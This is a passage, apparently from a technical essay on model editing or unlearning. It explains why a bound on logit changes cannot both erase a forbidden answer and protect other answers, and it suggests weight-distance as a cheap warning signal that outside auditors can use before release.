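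That guarantee is less useful than it seems because it also covers the forget set. Suppose the limit ensures that no logit changes by more than $\kappa$ on any input, and the model's forbidden answer leads its nearest rival by 10. To remove that lead, the edit has to move at least one of the two logits by 5 or more, so $\kappa$ must be at least 5. The limit then no longer protects any other answer that leads by less than 10. To protect those answers while removing the forbidden one, the developer has to know which directions the retained text uses, which again depends on a sample of text.

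A weight measurement is easier to defend as a warning than as a limit. It takes almost no computation, and an outside auditor who has both sets of weights can make it without trusting the developer's choice of tests. Suppose earlier edits to a model moved its weights by a distance of about 1, and a new edit with similar test scores moves them by 50. The larger distance doesn't prove that the new edit did damage, but it is a good reason to test the model more widely before release. An unusually short distance is also worth checking, because rounding may erase the edit. Comparing edits to the same model avoids the unsolved problem of converting distances between model sizes.
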